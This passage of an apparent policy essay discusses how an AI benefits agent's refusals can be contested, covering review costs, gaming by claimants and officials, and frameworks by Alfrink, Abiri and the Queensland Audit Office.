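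Continuing the payments also changes who loses money when reviews are slow. At the 60 per cent contest rate, 2,080 of the people challenging a finding don't qualify, so each extra week of waiting costs the agency about $390,000. Twelve reviewers cost $72,000 a month, so the agency has a strong financial reason to hire them. If the payments stopped instead, wrongly refused claimants would go without money while they waited, and the agency would save money by reviewing slowly.

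Some people will file hopeless challenges to keep the payments coming. In the worst case, all 4,000 would, and the agency would need 20 reviewers. Deciding challenges quickly is the best deterrent, because a dishonest claimant whose challenge is decided in ten days gains at most $267 and may have to repay it. People may also learn from the published rule what to fake. The agency can reduce that risk by checking important documents with whoever issued them, and it doesn't have to publish how it selects claims for fraud checks.

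Agencies can game the requirements too. An official who wants better figures could record refusals as "withdrawn" claims, or persuade people to drop their appeals. The auditor should therefore start from bank records of stopped payments and work back to the decisions. The agent can still approve the other 96,000 claims immediately.

### How other frameworks compare

Alfrink and colleagues' framework lists five features of a contestable system, including human review and tools for outside scrutiny, and six practices for developing one. It doesn't define what counts as passing, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same agency. Unlike the ten requirements, it includes involving affected people before anyone builds the system, letting third parties represent them, and letting groups challenge decisions together. Group challenges would suit the benefits agent because 300 people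 with the same problem could share one representative.

The camera-car study explored the framework with a two-minute video in which residents contest an imaginary car that looks for rubbish in the streets, and the city improves the system. The researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants and identified 13 challenges from the interviews. Nobody contested a real decision, so the study is evidence of what officials expect to go wrong, not of whether the design works.

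Contracts typically last three years, and a city that learns it needs more transparency may have to wait for the next contract to get it. A newly elected council can change a policy while the old version stays in the software. The civil servants also worried about "reporting inequality", where affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and so get better service. A benefits agency that retrained its agent only on successful appeals would have the same problem, because it would learn mostly from people who know how to complain. Errors found in the random sample are a better source of training data.

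Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to build a model with five loops. In three, people challenge individual decisions, the development of the system and the policy behind it. The other two feed patterns found across many appeals back to the developers and the policymakers. System-wide correction and published statistics would give the benefits agent much of what those two loops provide.

Abiri focuses on whether people accept an AI system's authority as rightful. He proposes that public institutions adopt the important rules, publish them in plain language with a log of changes, and give people an impartial review by a published deadline. Silence should not count as a refusal. He also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. The benefits agency should adopt this register, with names removed, because it would let claimants find others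 with the same problem.

However, people's acceptance of a decision is a poor measure of whether it is correct. Abiri cites survey research in China in which policies, even online censorship, seemed more legitimate simply because they were put in legal form. A claimant might accept a wrong refusal because a polite reviewer explained it well. Abiri also warns against reviews that are only for show. Planting known errors among the decisions under review would help to expose them.

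Advice for managers often comes as questions. Guerrero, writing for the Queensland Audit Office, suggests that leaders ask whether they have controls and how well those controls are working. A manager can answer such questions sincerely and still be wrong, so the questions work best when paired with a test. Guerrero also warns that suppliers add AI to existing programs, sometimes without users knowing. An auditor should therefore begin by listing every program that can stop a payment, whether or not anyone in the agency calls it an agent.
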